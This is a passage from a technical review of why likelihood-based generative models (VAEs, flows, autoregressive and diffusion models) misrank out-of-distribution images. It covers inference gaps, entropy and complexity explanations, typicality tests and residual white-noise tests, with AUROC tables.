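In the linear VAE, an encoder error can be hard to correct by sampling. For the ordinary input A = (0.5, 0.1), the true posterior has mean 0.495 and variance 1/101. If the encoder outputs exactly this posterior, w equals p(x) for every latent, so a single sample gives log p(x) without noise.

Now suppose the encoder outputs the right variance but places the mean 0.5 too high. The inference gap becomes

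> 0.5² / (2/101) ≈ 12.6 nats

and the ELBO falls from −0.2 to −12.8. Single values of log w scatter around −12.8 with a standard deviation of about 5 nats. Averaging 100 of them reduces the standard deviation to 0.5, and averaging a million makes it negligible, but the average stays at −12.8.

Importance weighting can close this gap, but slowly. The encoder's mean is five standard deviations from the true one, so its samples almost never reach the center of the true posterior. With 100 samples, the estimate is typically still 4 to 5 nats too low. Getting within about a nat takes roughly e¹²·⁶, or 300,000, samples. In general, the exponent is the divergence from the true posterior to the encoder's distribution, while the inference gap uses the reverse divergence. The two are equal here because both Gaussians have the same width.

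An error of this size would not change the ranking in the earlier example, where the distant input B = (8, 0) had a log-likelihood of −31.2. But the gap grows with the square of the error in the encoder's mean. If the encoder misplaced A's mean by 1 and still matched B's posterior exactly, A's gap would be 50.5 nats and its ELBO −50.7. The ELBO would then rank A, the ordinary input, as further out of distribution than B.

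Importance weighting with 1,000 samples would nearly always restore the correct order in this case. It would typically raise A's score to about −25, which is still far too low but above B's −31.2. If log p(x) ranks the inputs correctly and encoder errors caused the reversal, more samples can therefore correct the ranking long before the estimate is accurate.

### A stronger check on the likelihood

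When the encoder's samples miss the posterior altogether, importance weighting can look stable and still be far too low. Annealed importance sampling offers a check that need not use the encoder. It starts from the prior and moves gradually to the true posterior through a series of intermediate distributions proportional to

> p(z) p(x|z)ᵗ

At t = 0 this is the prior, and at t = 1 it is proportional to the posterior. The procedure goes as follows:

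1. Draw a latent from the prior and give it a weight of 1.
2. Raise t by a small step and multiply the weight by p(x|z) to the power of that step.
3. Move the latent by a random procedure that leaves the new intermediate distribution unchanged.
4. Repeat the last two steps until t reaches 1.
5. Run many such chains, average their final weights, and take the logarithm.

Cremer and colleagues moved the latents by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats a latent as a particle on a landscape whose height is the negative log-density. HMC gives the particle a random push, follows its motion for a few steps using the gradient, and then accepts or rejects the end point. For each image, they ran 100 chains through 10,000 intermediate distributions with 10 motion steps at each, which takes about 10 million gradient computations through the decoder. Both this estimate and an importance-weighted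 one with 5,000 samples are lower bounds on log p(x) on average, so they used the higher of the two.

They also checked the estimates against an upper bound on log p(x). When the model generates an image, the latent that produced it is an exact sample from the true posterior, and running a chain backward from that latent gives the upper bound. The upper and lower bounds were within 0.1 nat of each other for images simulated by the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST models, and within 1 nat for binarized CIFAR-10. The check would have taken unreasonably long with the original CIFAR-10 images.

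This validation applies to real images only if they resemble the images the model generates. Cremer and colleagues state this assumption for their own data, where it is reasonable, but it may well fail for OOD images. Even a validated sampler can therefore leave an unknown error on those images.

### Whether a tighter estimate detects better

A more accurate likelihood estimate is not necessarily a better detection score. Suppose an in-distribution image has a log-likelihood of −100 and an inference gap of 3 nats, while an out-of-distribution image has a log-likelihood of −95 and a gap of 12. Their ELBOs are −103 and −107, so the ELBO correctly ranks the out-of-distribution image as less familiar. Closing both gaps would reverse the order and rank the out-of-distribution image as more familiar.

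Gaps may be larger on foreign images, since training fits the encoder and the shapes of the posteriors only to the training data. Xiao and colleagues rely on this in their Likelihood Regret score, which roughly measures each input's amortization gap. But gaps may also grow with image complexity. In Cremer and colleagues' experiments, the gap grew from 2.8 nats on MNIST to 7.3 on Fashion-MNIST and 52 on binarized CIFAR-10. A simple foreign image could therefore have a smaller gap than a complex familiar one, and a tighter estimate would then help detection.

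Sampling noise is unlikely to explain an AUROC below 0.5. Random noise in a score usually pulls the AUROC toward 0.5, so if a detector ranks most pairs in the wrong order, removing the noise would tend to make its AUROC slightly worse.

Experiments with importance-weighted scores still show the reversals. Xiao and colleagues used such an estimate for their likelihood baseline, whose AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was only 0.193. They do not state the number of samples, but report that the estimate took around 0.3 seconds per image.

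Any remaining gap is unlikely to explain the SVHN result. The estimated log-likelihoods were higher for SVHN by more than 1,000 nats per image on average. The true averages could have the opposite order only if the gap left after importance weighting were over 1,000 nats larger for CIFAR-10 images than for SVHN images. The 52-nat gap that Cremer and colleagues measured is about a twentieth of that, although it comes from a different VAE and binarized images, and full-color images may have larger gaps. Glow and PixelCNN, which have no inference gap, also assign higher likelihoods to SVHN.

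Chauhan and colleagues also used importance weighting and found reversals. Their VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST gave higher likelihoods to digits than to clothing, and their VAE trained on CelebA portraits gave high likelihoods to German traffic signs.

Better sampling cannot remove the pixel bias traced to the observation model. In the earlier Bernoulli example, log p(x|z) for the mid-gray image is at most −543 nats for every latent z. Since p(x) is an average of p(x|z) over the prior, log p(x) cannot exceed −543 nats either, so even computing p(x) exactly would keep the bias.

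### Better samples for the reconstruction term

Some detectors use better posterior samples without estimating the likelihood. Peis, Ma and Hernández-Lobato (2022), in *Missing Data Imputation and Acquisition with Deep Hierarchical Models*, describe the reconstruction term as a natural score for outliers and note that existing methods estimate it with samples from the encoder's Gaussian. They use HMC to bring latents closer to the true posterior and also train the decoder on the resulting latents. On image data, each chain starts from the encoder's sample and runs for 10 iterations of 5 motion steps.

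HMC improved how well the models fit the data. On all ten tabular datasets, the single-layer model with HMC assigned higher probability to the observed features than the single-layer Gaussian model did. It also predicted missing pixels better on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

HMC's effect on outlier detection is less clear. Peng (2022), in *Outlier Detection with Hierarchical VAEs and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, credits Peis and colleagues with finding that HMC makes outlier detection worse despite improving reconstruction. But in the abstract of their paper's first version, Peis and colleagues claim that their model outperforms existing baselines at identifying outliers with missing features. That model combines HMC with several layers of latents, so it could outperform the baselines even if HMC itself makes detection worse. The reported harm should count as unconfirmed.

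Peng's own experiments provide more direct evidence. This master's thesis uses nearly the same VAE architecture as Xiao and colleagues, with 90 latent coordinates and a categorical observation model. Peng trained each VAE for 100 passes over the data with the ELBO and then for three more with HMC. The average reconstruction term on in-distribution images rose from −2,143 to −2,060 for Fashion-MNIST and from −12,572 to −12,303 for CIFAR-10. The AUROCs of the reconstruction term, for the models with one layer of latents, were:

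| Trained on | OOD images | Ordinary VAE | VAE with HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.133 | 0.113 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Constant | 0.976 | 0.871 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.133 | 0.141 |
| CIFAR-10 | Constant | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |

HMC had almost no effect on the two standard reversals. The only large change was a drop in detection performance on constant images for the model trained on Fashion-MNIST. The version with three layers of latents had a similar drop there, from 0.984 to 0.892. Peng attributes this to HMC finding better latents for both out-of-distribution and in-distribution images, which improves the reconstructions of both.

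These results say little about the likelihood itself. Even with perfect posterior samples, the reconstruction term is

> E{ log p(x|z) } = log p(x) + KL( p(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

where the average is over the true posterior. The score therefore remains above log p(x) by the KL regularizer that a perfect encoder would have. HMC also supplies samples without a density for them, so Peng could not simply put them into the ratio w. In addition, the three extra rounds of training changed the decoder, so the comparison mixes better sampling with a different model.

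Peng also tested the improvement itself as a score, expecting HMC to raise the reconstruction term more for foreign images. For the single-layer model trained on Fashion-MNIST, the AUROC was 0.863 for MNIST, 0.866 for noise and 0.536 for constant images. For the one trained on CIFAR-10, it was 0.659 for SVHN, 0.853 for noise and 0.535 for constant images. All six values are above 0.5, which fits the idea that the encoder makes larger errors on foreign images and that correcting them discards useful information. But the measurement is rough, because Peng had tuned HMC's step size on familiar images, and for foreign ones the sampler often accepted or rejected nearly every move.

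None of these detection experiments isolates the effect of the number of samples. Choi and colleagues used 16 and Chauhan and colleagues used 100, but their VAEs also differed in observation model and training data. Xiao and colleagues did not compare AUROCs at different sample counts. A direct test would score the same images under one trained VAE using the ELBO, importance weighting at increasing values of k, and annealed importance sampling. Reporting the average gap for each image set alongside the AUROC would show whether a change in detection came from a smaller gap on familiar images or on foreign ones.

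## Why models with exact likelihoods fail too

For a normalizing flow such as Glow, log p(x) is the log-density of a latent the same size as the image, plus a volume term for how much the invertible map stretches space around the image. For an autoregressive model such as PixelCNN, it is the sum of the log-probabilities of the correct pixel values, each given the ones before it. Neither model has an inference gap, yet both show the reversal. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) reports a likelihood AUROC of 0.083 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, for both Glow and PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN. The inference gap therefore cannot be the whole cause of the VAE's failure.

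### Entropy in the average likelihood

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the reversal with an identity that holds for any model p and any data distribution Q:

> E_Q{ log p(x) } = − KL( Q ‖ p ) − H(Q)

The KL divergence measures how badly the model fits the data, which is what a detector should respond to. The entropy H(Q) does not depend on the model, so it does not affect training, but it can differ greatly between the two datasets a detector has to tell apart. When the model is perfect, the difference between two such averages is the formula that Kim and colleagues apply to tables.

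Suppose the training images consist of 3,072 independent pixel values, each from a standard normal distribution, and the model matches this distribution exactly. The OOD images also have independent normal values with mean 0, but their variance is 0.25. In nats per value:

| | Training distribution | OOD distribution |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the model | 0 | 0.318 |
| Entropy | 1.419 | 0.726 |
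| Average log-likelihood | −1.419 | −1.044 |

The OOD images score 0.375 nats per value higher than the in-distribution images, or 1,152 nats per image. That is 0.54 bits per value, close to the 0.49 by which the VAE of Xiao and colleagues scored SVHN higher than CIFAR-10. The divergence lowers the OOD images' score by 977 nats, but their lower entropy raises it by 2,129.

OOD images can score higher on average even if most of them do not score higher individually. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem fill this gap in the argument with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can fall far from its mean. In the example, the difference between the scores of a random OOD image and a random training image has a mean of 1,152 nats and a standard deviation of about 40, so by the inequality the OOD image scores higher in at least 99.8% of pairs. The AUROC is therefore practically 0,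 whereas it would be about 0.30 if each image had one pixel value instead of 3,072.

Entropy is a less certain explanation for the reversal on real images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem inferred from appearance that CIFAR-10 has higher entropy than SVHN. They did not measure the entropy of any dataset, which is very difficult in thousands of dimensions. A model's average BPD on a dataset is only an upper limit on the dataset's entropy. Glow's results put this limit at about 2.06 bits per value for SVHN and about 3.46 for CIFAR-10, which does not prove that CIFAR-10 has higher entropy.

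They also acknowledge that if the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs gives house numbers no probability, the divergence is infinite, and a perfect model would give every house number a likelihood of zero. Real models don't, so imperfect fit is probably part of the reason detection fails.

### Pixel variance

Nalisnick and colleagues had earlier proposed an explanation that uses only the means and variances of the pixels. They first split Glow's log-likelihood into a latent density term and a volume term. The latent density was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as a detector requires, but the volume term was higher by enough to give SVHN the higher total. They then trained a Glow whose volume term is the same for every image. SVHN still scored higher, so the reversal does not require a varying volume term.

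For the analysis, they approximated log p(x) by a quadratic function around a point x₀. If both datasets have their mean at x₀, the linear terms cancel and leave

> E_Q{ log p(x) } − E_P{ log p(x) } ≈ ½ Tr{ ∇² log p(x₀) · (Σ_Q − Σ_P) }

Here P is the training distribution, Σ_P and Σ_Q are the covariance matrices of the two datasets, ∇² log p is the matrix of second derivatives, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The formula is exact in the Gaussian example. The second derivative is −1 and the variance differs by −0.75, which again gives 0.375 nats per value.

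For the constant-volume Glow, the formula predicts a higher likelihood for the dataset with the smaller variance, whatever weights the model learns. Summed over all pixel positions, SVHN's variances in the three color channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, and CIFAR-10's are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1. Because SVHN has smaller variances and a similar mean, Nalisnick and colleagues say it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Consistent with this analysis, moving all pixel values toward mid-gray, which shrinks the variance, raised the likelihood of both datasets, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows did not remove the reversal.

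Nalisnick and colleagues call the approximation crude, and a later experiment contradicts it as a general explanation. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) added faint Gaussian noise to SVHN and scored the images with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The noise raised SVHN's pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, but the noisy images scored lower than the CIFAR-10 images. (Lu and colleagues give 0.0064 as the variance of the noise, but the reported change fits a standard deviation of 0.0064, less than two of the 256 brightness levels.) Noise this faint hardly affects how widely each pixel varies, but it makes a pixel harder to predict from its neighbors.

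### Predicting pixels from their neighbors

Neighboring pixels are central to the explanation by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. They studied flows built from coupling layers, including RealNVP and Glow. A coupling layer leaves one part of the image, x₁, unchanged and uses it to transform the rest, x₂:

> y₂ = ( x₂ + t(x₁) ) · exp( s(x₁) )

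A neural network computes the shift t and the scale s, and the layer adds the sum of its s values to log p(x). Large s values raise the likelihood, but they also magnify y₂, which lowers the latent density unless x₂ + t(x₁) is close to zero. An image therefore gets a high likelihood if the network predicts x₂ accurately from x₁.

With the common checkerboard pattern, every pixel in x₂ has neighbors in x₁, and neighboring pixels usually have similar colors. A small RealNVP trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains no digits, easily predicted the missing pixels of MNIST digits. The s values were largest in backgrounds and other single-color patches, which simple images have more of.

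Kirichenko and colleagues then split the images into top and bottom halves, so the network could no longer rely on adjacent pixels. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, but the following layers predicted their halves almost perfectly, even for digits. Because a network trained only on clothing cannot predict half a digit from the other half, the first layer must have encoded information about the top half into the bottom half, where the second layer could decode it.

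Limiting this capacity with a narrow bottleneck in the prediction networks helped. A flow trained on Fashion-MNIST then gave digits lower likelihoods than clothing, while the likelihoods of clothing stayed about the same. A flow trained on CelebA portraits also improved, but still gave SVHN slightly higher likelihoods than the portraits.

Lu and colleagues provide indirect support. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by Glow's log-likelihood and compared this ranking with the rankings by its two parts, the volume term and the latent density. The rank correlation was 0.9975 with the volume term and 0.588 with the latent density. In Glow, the volume term differs between images only through the s values, so these values almost entirely determine the likelihood ranking.

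These results undermine the premise that a well-trained model approximates the data density away from the training data. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood cannot guarantee this. For any bounded density and any finite set of OOD images, there is another density with the same values on the training images and arbitrarily high values on the OOD images. The extra density can occupy tiny regions around the OOD images and take its probability from regions with no training images. Both densities have the same training likelihood, so the architecture and training procedure determine which kind of solution the model learns.

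The flows were flexible enough to separate the datasets. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN, it did so. Flows also separated the datasets better when trained on embeddings from EfficientNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.73, and it was close to 1 for flows trained on the embeddings of SVHN or CelebA. The embeddings have 1,792 dimensions, more than half as many as the images, so their smaller size alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

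Embeddings don't guarantee good detection, however. Kim and colleagues trained their simple flow on embeddings of five image datasets. It had the highest AUROC of seven deep detectors on all five, but the values ranged from 0.95 for CIFAR-10 to 0.58 for SVHN.

Like flows, autoregressive models can predict a pixel largely from adjacent ones, so local correlations matter for them too. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) describes an autoregressive model in which each pixel depends only on a small surrounding region. Its samples are locally consistent but have no clear meaning.

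### Complexity and compression

Serrà and colleagues looked for an explanation that does not depend on the type of model. They measured an image's complexity as L(x), the size of its losslessly compressed file in bits per pixel value. They then made images of varying complexity by averaging random noise over blocks, from single pixels up to the whole image. The log-likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose steadily as the blocks grew and the images became simpler.

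Across twelve datasets, the correlation between L(x) and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on Fashion-MNIST. Pooling datasets as different as constant images and noise makes such correlations stronger than they would be within one dataset. A more direct comparison uses PNG file size, which requires no training, as the detection score. Its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.077, almost the same as Glow's 0.083. Against traffic signs, the AUROC was 0.356 for file size and 0.609 for Glow, so Glow had learned something about CIFAR-10 that compression does not measure.

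Their proposed correction subtracts the complexity:

> S(x) = BPD(x) − L(x)

A higher S indicates that an image is more likely to be out-of-distribution. A compressor implicitly assigns a higher probability to images with shorter files, so S compares the trained model with a general-purpose one. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that this should help because the average log-likelihood under each model contains the same term, −H(Q). The entropy therefore cancels, leaving only the difference between two KL divergences.

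With models trained on CIFAR-10 and the compressor FLIF, the AUROCs were:

| OOD images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
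| Noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The correction can work with one compressor and fail with another. For a Glow model trained on Fashion-MNIST, the AUROC for detecting MNIST was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000.

Researchers have found the same bias in newer models. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) reports that the log-likelihoods of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, correlate strongly with PNG file size. The images with the highest density are blurry or look like cartoons. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) finds that image complexity strongly affects the parts of a diffusion model's ELBO that come from low noise levels. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms the bias for rectified flows, a related type of model.

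### Training on the most complex images

Lu and colleagues tested how far this preference for simple images depends on the training data. They used Glow, a score-based diffusion model, the autoregressive models PixelCNN++ and iGPT, and two networks that turn images into features, I-JEPA and DINOv2. The feature networks have no likelihood, so the researchers estimated a density from how much each network stretches space around an image, much like a flow's volume term.

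Lu and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by estimated density and compared the rankings with one by JPEG file size, from smallest to largest. The rank correlation was 0.90 for PixelCNN++, 0.76 for the diffusion model, 0.73 for iGPT and 0.58 for I-JEPA. The models' rankings were also similar to one another, with a correlation of 0.89 between PixelCNN++ and the diffusion model. The exception was DINOv2, whose correlations with most of the other models were near zero. Lu and colleagues suspect that enlarging the small CIFAR-10 images for a high-resolution network caused this, because DINOv2 followed the general pattern on ImageNet pictures of eagles.

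A ranking within one dataset does not show that a model is wrong, since simple photographs may really have a higher density under the true distribution. The retraining experiments are harder to explain this way. Lu and colleagues took the tenth of the training images with the lowest estimated density, which were the most complex ones, and trained new models on those alone. They also trained models on the single lowest-density image, which was the same image for iGPT, PixelCNN++ and Glow. The rank correlations with the model trained on all of CIFAR-10 were as follows, with two values where they tested two stages of training:

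| Model | Untrained | Most complex tenth | One image |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT | 0.03 | 0.80, 0.94 | 0.96, 0.94 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.02 | 0.91, 0.98 | 0.13, 0.13 |
| Glow | 0.48 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.89, 0.84 |

Models trained only on complex images still gave simple ones higher densities, so the preference does not come from simple images in the training set. Glow's architecture somewhat favors simple images even before training, whereas iGPT and PixelCNN++ acquire the preference during training. When PixelCNN++ was trained on a single image, it no longer preferred simple images, and its ranking of the test images depended more on how closely they resembled the training image. Lu and colleagues suspect that it overfitted that image's colors and textures.

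They also corrected Glow's likelihoods with JPEG file sizes, but the corrected ranking still had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking by file size. This is surprising, since the correction is meant to remove that dependence. One possible reason is that JPEG discards fine detail, so file sizes may vary too little between images to offset the differences in likelihood.

Lu and colleagues did not test a VAE. They say it is an open problem why the models assign higher likelihoods to simple images.

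### Adding entropy to the test images

If low entropy causes the reversal, adding entropy to the OOD images should undo it. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, added Gaussian noise to SVHN images and scored them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The AUROC rose with the noise level and was close to 1 once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

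So little noise is enough because noise with a standard deviation of just 0.01 has an entropy of about 3.4 bits per value at the scale used for BPD. An image with independent noise added has at least the entropy of the noise, so no model can average below about 3.4 BPD on such images. That limit is only slightly below the 3.46 BPD that Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow model averaged on CIFAR-10.

A real detector does not know which images to disturb. Kim and Yoon therefore add noise to every test image, with standard deviation

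> (1 − λ) · α

where α is a constant and λ is the image's similarity to the closest training image. They measure λ with features from ResNet-152, a classifier trained on ImageNet. The flow then scores the noisy image. With a residual flow, which has no coupling layers, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 0.026 to 0.992. The low starting value also means that coupling layers are not necessary for the reversal.

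However, λ alone reached 0.995, so the flow added nothing to detection on this pair. A variant that gave the flow only the noise, without the image, reached 0.994. Since λ had set the strength of that noise, the flow was effectively converting λ into another score.

Kim and Yoon also replaced λ with random values that had an AUROC of only about 0.76. When the flow was trained on SVHN and CIFAR-10 was the OOD set, their method raised this to 0.82, but the flow's plain likelihood reached 0.997 on the same pair. The experiments are good evidence that entropy can control a flow's likelihood, but weaker evidence that the method works well as a detector.

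### Which explanations apply to VAEs

The entropy identity applies to a VAE's likelihood without any change. For the ELBO, it has one more term:

> E_Q{ ELBO(x) } = − KL( Q ‖ p ) − H(Q) − E_Q{ inference gap }

A dataset's entropy is the same whichever model scores it, so differences between models must come from the other terms. In the results of Xiao and colleagues, the VAE averaged only 0.07 BPD worse than Glow on CIFAR-10 (4.12 versus 4.05), but 0.98 BPD worse on SVHN (3.63 versus 2.65). Taken at face value, these figures mean that the VAE fits SVHN much worse than Glow does, which is why its likelihoods differ less between the two datasets. The poorer fit helps detection, but the VAE still gives SVHN a higher average likelihood than CIFAR-10.

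The variance analysis applies only partly. It predicts that moving pixels toward mid-gray raises the likelihood, but Chauhan and colleagues measured a pixel bias that favors black and white over gray. The contrast bias they found fits the analysis with the categorical decoder but not with the continuous Bernoulli decoder.

The mechanism in coupling layers does not apply to a standard VAE, because its decoder has no access to neighboring pixel values. Correlations between pixels must come from the latents. In VAEs with several layers of latents, however, some layers can encode generic low-level features. Smooth images can still have an advantage, because a short latent code can describe them more completely. For example, the VAE of Yamaç and colleagues reconstructed blurred photographs better than clean ones.

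The complexity bias does carry over, but the correction is less reliable. Xiao and colleagues applied it to their VAEs with two compressors:

| Trained on | OOD images | Likelihood | Corrected, PNG | Corrected, JPEG2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.193 | 0.912 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.465 | 0.641 | 0.564 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.494 | 0.624 | 0.315 |
| CIFAR-10 | Constant | 0.258 | 1 | 1 |
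| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 1 | 0.032 | 0.054 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.201 | 0.946 | 0.553 |

The correction fixes the result for SVHN but fails on noise, which the plain likelihood detected perfectly. Xiao and colleagues attribute the failure on noise to the VAE's narrower range of likelihoods, which lets the large difference in file size between noise and photographs outweigh the difference in likelihood.

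The suspected mix-up of units in the noise figures could also have contributed to the failure. Compressed noise takes at least 8 bits per value, so the VAE's reported 5.98 gives a corrected score of −2 or lower, which makes noise look familiar. If the 5.98 is in nats, it equals 8.6 bits, and the corrected score would be about 2.6 higher. Measuring how much of the failure comes from the VAE would then require recomputing the correction in consistent units.

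## Whether low density is the right meaning of out-of-distribution

Even a model that matched the training distribution exactly would be a reliable detector only if OOD inputs had low density under that distribution. Researchers disagree about whether they do. Some accept that house numbers may have high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs, and propose testing whether an input is typical rather than whether its density is low. Others object that density depends on how the data are recorded, so density alone cannot define an anomaly. A third group defends the low-density rule and argues that the models wrongly assign high density to house numbers.

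### Typical inputs and likely inputs

Samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian, like the latents discussed earlier, lie in a thin shell around a center of higher density. In 3,072 dimensions, one for each pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image, the log-density of a standard normal distribution at distance r from the center is r²/2 below its peak. The squared distance averages 3,072, so a sample's log-density is on average 1,536 nats below that of the center. Yet nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58 units from the center, because the volume at a given distance grows fast enough to outweigh the falling density. Under a density threshold, the center would count as the most in-distribution point, even though samples almost never fall near it.

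The typical set is the region that holds nearly all of the samples. A sequence of N independent draws from p belongs to it if

> | −(1/N) Σ log p(xₙ) − H(p) | ≤ ε

where H(p) is the entropy, the average of −log p(x), and ε is a small tolerance. For one draw from the Gaussian, the condition becomes ½ |‖x‖² − 3,072| ≤ ε, which describes a thin shell.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this definition into a detector. They had noticed that a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers, despite giving them higher likelihoods than its training images. Their test works on a batch of M images:

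1. Estimate the model's entropy as the average of −log p(x) over the training images.
2. Draw many batches of M images from held-out in-distribution data, and record how far each batch's average is from that estimate.
3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these distances.
4. Flag a new batch if its average is farther away than the threshold.

The share of OOD batches that the test flagged depended heavily on M:

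| Model and training set | OOD images | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| VAE, Fashion-MNIST | notMNIST | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | notMNIST | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

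False alarm rates for these models were between 1% and 5%. Larger batches help because averaging over M images narrows the spread of the averages by a factor of √M. But all the images in a batch must come from the same source, and a detector that screens a classifier's inputs usually has to test them one at a time. With a single image, the test is only a two-sided likelihood threshold.

Larger batches do not help if the two sets have the same average likelihood, as with PixelCNN and notMNIST. For a Glow trained on CelebA, CIFAR-10 images had an average likelihood even closer to the training average than new portraits did. No threshold on this distance could flag the CIFAR-10 images without also flagging the portraits.

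Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, ask why the typical set should define normality. In sequences of 100 independent bits, each with a 75% chance of being 1, the sequence of all ones is not typical, but it is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular typical sequence with 75 ones and 25 zeros. Replacing one of those sequences in the typical set with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability. Small size and high total probability therefore don't single out the typical set.

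The Gaussian's center raises the same problem. The German machine-learning group appliedAI TransferLab points out in an article on density-based detection that the region around the center is more probable than any part of the shell with the same volume. The center looks odd only if we group points by their distance from it.

Still, an engineer who received 100 ones from a sensor would be right to suspect the sensor. A sensor stuck at one produces that sequence every time, whereas few plausible faults would produce a particular mixture of ones and zeros. The engineer is relying on an idea of what else could have generated the data, which p(x) does not include.

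### Testing a single image for leftover patterns

A single image contains thousands of values, so a test can treat those values as its sample instead of collecting a batch. Wang, Dai and colleagues, in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020), predict each value from the ones before it and keep the prediction errors. For in-distribution images, the rescaled errors should be white noise, meaning that they have equal variance and no correlation with one another. In an unfamiliar image, the predictions should miss some of the structure, which leaves the errors correlated. The score is

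> Q = d · Σ ρₗ²

where d is the number of values and ρₗ is the correlation between errors l positions apart. The sum includes only separations that connect vertically aligned pixels.

This test can detect patterns that a typicality test misses. Suppose the errors alternate between two values whose squares add up to 2. Their average square is 1, as for a typical Gaussian sample, but errors two positions apart are perfectly correlated.

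Wang and colleagues applied the test to a VAE with 64 latent coordinates, by fitting a linear predictor to its reconstruction errors. They also applied it to a plain multivariate Gaussian fitted to the pixels. The AUROCs for single images were:

| Trained on | OOD images | VAE, likelihood | VAE, two-sided | VAE, white noise | Gaussian, likelihood | Gaussian, white noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
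| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.92 |

The white-noise test never fell below chance, although the two-sided threshold did better with the VAE on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. More surprisingly, the Gaussian model, which contains only means and covariances, shows the same reversal as deep models, and its white-noise score separates the datasets well in most pairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that the standard pairs mostly test low-level differences between images, and that the reversal need not come from a fault specific to deep models.

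The experiment on differences in content used CIFAR-10 for training and non-overlapping CIFAR-100 categories as the OOD set. The VAE's white-noise test scored 0.84, compared with 0.51 for the likelihood. On artificially generated images with smaller differences in content, the white-noise test no longer consistently beat the likelihood.

Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, use a continuous normalizing flow, which gradually transforms noise into an image and can also run backward. Running it backward on an image gives 3,072 noise values. If the image is in-distribution and the model is accurate, these should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. One statistic compares their distribution with the normal curve, and another measures how uneven their power spectrum is, which reveals correlations. The detector ranks each statistic against held-out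 in-distribution images and uses the more extreme rank as its score. The AUROCs, all from the same flow for each training set, were:

| Trained on | OOD images | Likelihood | Typicality | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |
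| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.910 |

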